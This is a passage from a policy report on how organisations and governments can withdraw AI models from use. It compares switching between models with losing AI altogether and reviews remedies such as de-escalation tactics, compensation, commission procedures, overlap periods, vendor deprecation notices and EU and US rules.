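Occupational identity may matter less for AI users than it did for cavalrymen. If fewer than half of the people in an occupation use a tool, using it can hardly be what makes someone a member. Software engineers may be an exception, because AI has already changed what many of them think their job is.

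New models also arrive every few months, so people have less time to become attached to one and companies have less reason to invest in it. PayPal now does less fine-tuning, which means training models further on the company's own examples, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that use of new models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many models, jumped on release and levelled off within weeks. But one new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly drew users from other versions of Sonnet. People can readily abandon a version and still prefer its maker, though the protest over GPT-4o shows that some become attached to a version too.

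### Losing one model and losing all of them

Suppose a support team handles 65 cases a day with its AI model, and would handle 62 with a rival model or 45 without AI. If the employer withdraws only the first model, the team will handle three fewer cases a day once it has switched to the rival. If the employer withdraws all AI, the team will handle 20 fewer.

The loss from switching models would still be three cases even if the team could handle only five unaided. A smooth switch between models is therefore almost no evidence of how people would cope without either. The Pentagon replaced Claude, for example, but that doesn't show how well its staff would manage without any language model.

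A government might withdraw a whole class of AI after a safety finding that applied to every advanced model, or a court might order it. Suppliers would then have a reason to oppose the order together, whereas when only one supplier loses a customer, its rivals have a reason to help that customer move. A worker who is good with AI could not take that skill to another employer under the same order. With no approved tool to do the same work, people would also have more reason to use AI secretly, as some Italians did when their country blocked ChatGPT.

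There is little direct evidence about withdrawing widely used AI. Italy's ban and the South Korean diary study were both brief, and METR's developers could refuse to work without AI. Executives' answers to Flanigan's survey are hypothetical and concern one vendor.

A court might also ban AI agents but allow chat models. People could then do some of the agents' work by asking a chat model for help with each step. They would lose less than under a complete ban but more than if they could switch to another agent.

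### Six predictions

Resistance is easiest to compare by counting exemption requests, missed deadlines and secret use for each regular user of a tool.

Staff are likely to put up much less resistance to losing a model if an approved rival does the work nearly as well, because they lose only the difference between the two. The Marine Corps gave up its tanks when the Army still had some, but the Air Force had no proven substitute for the A-10.

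Teams whose automated workflows depend on a model will probably miss more deadlines than teams that only chat with it, because they have to rebuild and test whatever they tailored to the old model, as Palantir did with the Maven system.

Withdrawing AI altogether should become harder the longer people have used it, since their unaided skills may fade and new systems may come to depend on it, as they did on VistA. The evidence on fading skill is mixed, as the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies show. Withdrawing a single model, however, could become easier over time as more rivals appear.

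People who learned their job with AI, like the newcomers at the German bank, should lose more output without it than colleagues who learned the job unaided, because they have less skill to fall back on. The conflicting results on novices from Italy's ban are a reason to doubt this prediction.

Staff will probably start preparing sooner if they believe the deadline, because waiting helps them only if the order might lapse. Marine tank crews who waited gave up their chance of promotion. The Pentagon gave its units less reason to hurry when it restarted the countdown to withdrawing Claude.

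Those who would bear most of the cost of a withdrawal would probably lead the opposition, even if many more people would benefit. Mammography clinics had little reason to drop their detection software while insurers paid extra for it. If a government withdrew AI, much of the cost would fall on the 1% of businesses that spend the most on it, while the gain in safety would be spread across the public.

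The percentages below are judgements, because the cases are too few to calculate probabilities.

| What matters | Observation that would refute the prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Staff who get a close rival request as many exemptions as staff who get nothing | 90% |
| Depth of workflow | Teams that only chat with a model miss as many deadlines as teams with automated workflows | 85% |
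| Time since adoption | After AI is withdrawn, people with three years' use slow down no more than similar people with six months' use | 65% |
| Experience of users | People who learned the job with AI lose no more output than those who learned it unaided | 65% |
| Credibility of the deadline | Teams that have seen one deadline slip prepare for the next as early as teams that have not | 75% |
| Who bears the cost | The heaviest spenders on AI oppose a withdrawal no more than light spenders in the same industry | 80% |

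### Would demand and competition decide the matter anyway?

None of these predictions depends on sunk costs or occupational identity. A critic could argue that even workflows and deadlines matter little, because firms will keep AI as long as customers want the goods and services it makes cheaper and competitors are ready to supply them. Collingridge himself listed competition among the obstacles to controlling a technology.

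Suppose two firms each earn 10 if both use AI or if neither does. If only one uses it, that firm earns 14 and the other earns 5. Each firm earns more with AI whatever the other does, so neither will give it up alone, even if its staff have no attachment to it. If a court bans AI for both, each still earns 10. But a national court may have no power over a competitor abroad, and countries can face the same problem with one another.

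Companies' behaviour gives this view some support. Nearly half of the companies in Marshall's survey replaced a working model within a year, despite everything they had built around the old one. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, describes businesses moving back and forth between OpenAI and Anthropic as each releases new models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that switching costs slow such moves, but that a large enough price gap outweighs those costs. Its example is Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek.

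But customers don't choose models on price alone. The same paper cites OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, when closed models, which only their developers can distribute, processed about 80% of the text on the platform. These cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (small pieces of text), compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. Switching models on OpenRouter is technically easy, so customers may have thought the extra quality was worth the money. They may also have had prompts and habits they didn't want to change.

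Competition makes one supplier's model easier to give up, because rivals offer replacements, but makes AI as a whole harder to give up, because any firm that does so alone falls behind. Users' demand for Claude did not stop the Pentagon from removing it, perhaps because other models could meet most of that demand.

Demand and competition also can't easily explain why one team moves in a week while another in the same company misses its deadline. They probably matter most to whether a withdrawal happens at all, while workflows, skills and deadlines have more influence on how long it takes. To see how much competition matters, a regulator could ask managers whether they would give up an AI tool if their competitors kept it, and whether they would if all their competitors had to give it up too. If most said no to the first question and yes to the second, competition would be the main obstacle.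 If most said no to both, they more likely found the tool too useful to lose.

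## Which measures have made withdrawal easier?

A manager who finds an AI tool too useful to lose will probably keep objecting to its withdrawal until offered a good substitute. Researchers have tested separate remedies for the other obstacles, some in experiments and others in large government programmes, but hardly any of the tests involved taking AI away from people.

### Getting decision-makers to stop

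De-escalation means reducing commitment to a failing course of action, either by abandoning it or by changing it substantially. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to make decision-makers respond to bad news. Three worked best: making failure less threatening to the decision-maker, setting a minimum target in advance and changing policy if the project missed it, and judging people on how they reached a decision rather than on how it turned out.

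Other researchers could not replicate the last finding. They found no effect when they repeated that part of the experiment as closely as they could, or when they tried again with more participants and stronger pressure on people to account for their decisions.

Minimum targets can backfire and make withdrawal less likely. In *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021), 123 business students decided whether a company should continue a disappointing car part whose market share had fallen to 23.75%. Of the students who had read that the share must be at least 25%, 72.6% chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of those given no minimum. Liang attributes this to the minimum becoming a goal in itself that seemed within reach. A similar experiment with a 10% minimum and a 9.5% share had results in the same direction, but they were less clear.

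However, nobody enforced the rule Liang tested, and the students could miss the target and still vote to continue. An organisation could let a tool's funding lapse automatically when the tool misses its target. People would still argue about near misses, but those who wanted to keep the tool would have to persuade someone to fund it again.

Having a different person decide whether to continue has better support. Among Liang's students with no minimum target, 35.5% of those who took over someone else's product continued it, compared with about two-thirds of those who had launched the product themselves. The gap nearly disappeared among students with a minimum target. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) found conditional support for the same measure in a working organisation, but not for reducing the risk of project failure. Guenzel's evidence on chief executives and the businesses they had bought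 is also consistent with having a different person decide.

Banks have tried closer monitoring and new decision-makers. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, found that both measures reduced escalation in commercial lending, but some staff avoided downgrading risky borrowers and lent them more. A loan officer who wants to keep control has a reason to avoid giving a poor rating if it brings in a supervisor. Similarly, if a team will lose its AI tool when the error rate passes 5%, someone outside the team should count the errors.

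In *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* (Keil and Robey, 1999), 42 information systems auditors judged the importance of 12 factors that might help to rescue or end a failing project. No factor always worked. In most cases, a senior manager, an internal auditor or an outside consultant started the change. This is useful evidence about who intervenes, but auditors may remember the role of other auditors more readily than that of other people.

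Denver's new airport shows how a substitute can make withdrawal easier. Its automated baggage system didn't work, and the airport could not open without a working baggage system. In August 1994 the mayor ordered a conventional system as a backup, and the airport opened the following February. The backup let the city stop waiting for the automated system without first admitting that it would never work properly.

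Reducing blame for stopping is the hardest of these measures to judge. Simonson and Staw's result supports it, and hospitals that changed their kidney formula could point to a national recommendation if anyone objected. Vanderbilt's Clickbusters contest gave prizes for reviewing alerts. But neither example shows whether the hospitals would have changed the formula without that protection, or whether the alerts would have been reviewed without prizes.

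### Paying people for what they lose

Guaranteed pay can persuade workers to accept a new technology even when they expect to lose their livelihood to it. In 1960 the US West Coast dockworkers' union accepted labour-saving methods in return for a fund of about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement and protected registered dockworkers' earnings. Trade then grew so fast that the earnings guarantee cost employers very little. Employers in New York agreed to a similar guarantee later in the decade and ended up paying thousands of dockworkers who had little work.

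Evidence on retraining is mixed. The United States long offered training and extended benefits to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications were assigned, largely by chance, to more or less lenient officials. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department matched participants with similar unemployed people and found that participants earned less over four years. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because people who sign up for training may differ from those who don't, and because he followed workers long enough for later gains to make up for earnings lost during training.

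The same programme offered some workers aged 50 or older half the difference between their old pay and a lower wage in a new job, up to a limit. Hyman, Kovak and Leive reported in 2024 that workers just old enough to qualify found jobs sooner and earned more in total than those just too young. They estimate that the scheme paid for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue. In a randomised trial in Canada in the 1990s, a similar payment had only a small effect on how many people found work, which means that much of the money went to people who would have taken the same jobs anyway.

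That waste can be large. Suppose an employer pays $5,000 to anyone who gives up an old tool by June. Eighty of its 100 staff would have done so without the money, and the offer persuades ten more. The employer spends

90 × $5,000 = $450,000,

or $45,000 for each person it persuaded. It could pay only those who refuse to move at first, but then everyone would have a reason to refuse.

These studies followed people who had lost their jobs, and none measured whether the promise of help made workers less opposed to the change. The Marine Corps offered its tank crews transfers and retraining before quickly withdrawing the tanks, but the crews were under orders. An employer could learn more by guaranteeing pay and rank in some randomly chosen offices before withdrawing a tool from every office, then comparing missed deadlines and requests for exemption between the two groups.

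### How a commission closed bases that Congress would not

Some opponents of a withdrawal have enough power to block it. In the decade after 1977, legal requirements and local opposition in Congress kept the Pentagon from closing any major base in the United States. Most members could agree that the country had too many bases, but each wanted the closures elsewhere.

Congress avoided this problem by limiting its own choices. Under a 1990 law, the Pentagon used published criteria to draw up a list of bases to close. An independent commission held hearings and could change the list. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list, though he could send it back once. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list within 45 days.

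Suppose a list closes bases in 30 of the 435 House districts. The 30 members from those districts will vote to reject it, but they can't save their own bases by trading votes, because nobody can remove a single base from the list. The other 405 have a reason to let the list through, since rejecting it would put their own bases back at risk. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list. All five rounds between 1988 and 2005 took effect, including the first, which used a slightly different procedure.

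This is strong evidence that the procedure can overcome local opposition, because the same Congress had blocked closures for years. The procedure doesn't ensure that the closures are good value, and the one-off cost of the 2005 round rose from an estimated $21 billion to about $35 billion. Congress later refused Pentagon requests for another round.

Legislators also have to let the commission start. A 2018 law created a similar commission for the Department of Veterans Affairs' hospitals and clinics, but it never met because a group of senators refused to advance its nominees in 2022. A government that wanted to withdraw AI from many agencies could put all the systems on one list, but it would need to agree on the procedure before anyone knew which systems were listed.

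### Overlap, second suppliers and practice without the tool

Running the old and new systems at the same time lets people compare them and go back if the new one fails. Microsoft promises customers of its cloud service a period of overlap between a retiring AI model and its replacement. It deprecates a generally available model 12 months after launch, limiting it to existing customers, and sets the retirement date at 18 months.

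The organisation pays for both a tool and its replacement while they overlap, and without a firm end date people have reason to put off switching, as they did with the Pentagon's travel system. Some software companies handle this by turning an old feature off for a few hours, weeks before they remove it for good, so that anyone who still depends on it finds out while there is time to act. No controlled study shows how long an overlap should last.

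A second supplier makes it easier to leave the first, as the Pentagon's trouble replacing Claude suggests. For example, if keeping a second model tested takes 100 hours a year and would save 600 hours in a forced switch, it is worthwhile when the yearly chance of a forced switch is above one in six. The second supplier doesn't help if a court or regulator withdraws every model of the same kind.

Practice without the tool should make withdrawal easier, and the best evidence comes from aviation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though they seldom practised. More of them had trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. For office work, this suggests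 practising the judgments that people usually leave to AI, rather than typing or formatting. But the sample was small, and nobody has shown that regular days without AI protect the skills of programmers or doctors. People also lose whatever time the AI would have saved on those days.

### Notice, consultation and continued access

In the classic experiment on consultation, Lester Coch and John French changed the jobs of several groups of workers at a Virginia pyjama factory in the 1940s. In the group that only received instructions, output stayed low and 17% of the workers quit within 40 days. In groups that helped to plan the change, directly or through representatives, output recovered and nobody quit in that time. However, each group had fewer than 20 people, and in a later experiment in a Norwegian shoe factory, participation made no difference to output. Consultation also takes time,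 and it can look like a sham if managers have already decided.

AI companies mainly offer notice. Their promises cover developers who reach a model through an API, a connection that lets other software use it:

| Company | Usual notice before a model closes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions, and as little as two weeks for previews |
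| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also lists a date for each current model before which the company does not expect to retire it, usually about a year after release. The company's formal notice can be close to the minimum. Customers using Claude Opus 4.5 learned on November 23, 2026 that Anthropic would retire it on January 22, 60 days later.

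OpenAI has not always given the six months' notice set out in its policy. On October 14, 2026, it announced that developers would lose access to the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, three months later. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement.

Long notice has a drawback when models improve quickly, because the recommended replacement can change before the deadline. In June 2026, OpenAI gave developers six months to leave GPT-5. In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement, but by November the company was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers who moved promptly may have had to test a second model to follow the latest advice, while those who waited could do the work once.

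People who use ChatGPT directly got much less warning, with 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would be retired. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised ample notice before any future retirement of the model, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). Business and university customers could keep using it in their customised versions of ChatGPT for another seven weeks, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains.

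OpenAI (2026) says that people who wanted GPT-4o back had needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming, and had liked its warmth. Before retiring GPT-4o again, the company changed the personality of later models and let users adjust the models' tone. These changes may help explain why so few people were still choosing GPT-4o by then.

Anthropic has taken steps to make retirement reversible. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This weakens one good reason to resist a withdrawal, the fear that nobody could undo it. But only Anthropic can bring a model back, and it has not promised to do so.

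Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3 by keeping it available after retiring it in January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose the model and developers can ask for access. The company doesn't promise this for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running. Continued access also defeats the purpose of withdrawing a model if the company is doing so because the model is dangerous.

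OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to retire a model faster over safety or security problems, so users can't count on notice and may have the least time to prepare when withdrawal is most urgent.

### Switching AI off for some tasks

An organisation can also withdraw AI from particular tasks or people. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, call this "algorithmic resignation" and propose building it into the software. A system might withhold its answer when it is very uncertain, or when the user knows enough to decide unaided. A law firm might let staff use ChatGPT for internal research but not for advice to clients. If a complete block would be too strict or unfair to some staff, the software could show a warning instead.

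Bhatt and Sargeant don't test their proposal, but it could make a later withdrawal easier, since people would keep doing some of the work themselves and be used to the AI being unavailable. However, the Polish colonoscopy results suggest that occasional unaided work may not be enough to protect a skill.

Bhatt and Sargeant also expect conflicts over who sets the limits. A hospital may want more use of an AI tool for efficiency while an insurer worries about the cost. Staff whose pay depends on speed would have a reason to bypass a block, perhaps by using a private account.

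### What the rules require

Rules can take some of the decision away from people with a stake in the tool. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for organisations to have procedures for decommissioning AI safely and to make someone responsible for switching off a system that doesn't perform as intended. The accompanying playbook, also voluntary, suggests planning for users' concerns, for other systems that depend on the AI and for the move to a replacement.

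US federal agencies have a stricter rule. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget gave them a year to apply minimum safeguards, including testing, monitoring and human oversight, to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. However, its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if applying it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Staff who depend on a system will naturally argue that a safeguard obstructs critical work, so the rule's strength depends on how often officials accept that argument. The rule does not cover national security systems.

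The European Union's AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than this report does, to mean stopping a system from reaching new customers. "Recall" means getting back or disabling a system that organisations already use. A company that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. A 2026 amendment postponed this duty to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

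Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the Act, normally giving it no more than 15 working days. The European Commission can ask providers of general-purpose models to do the same. Replacing a model in a working application often takes longer than 15 working days, so a business that first learns of a recall from the order could lose the tool before its replacement is ready.
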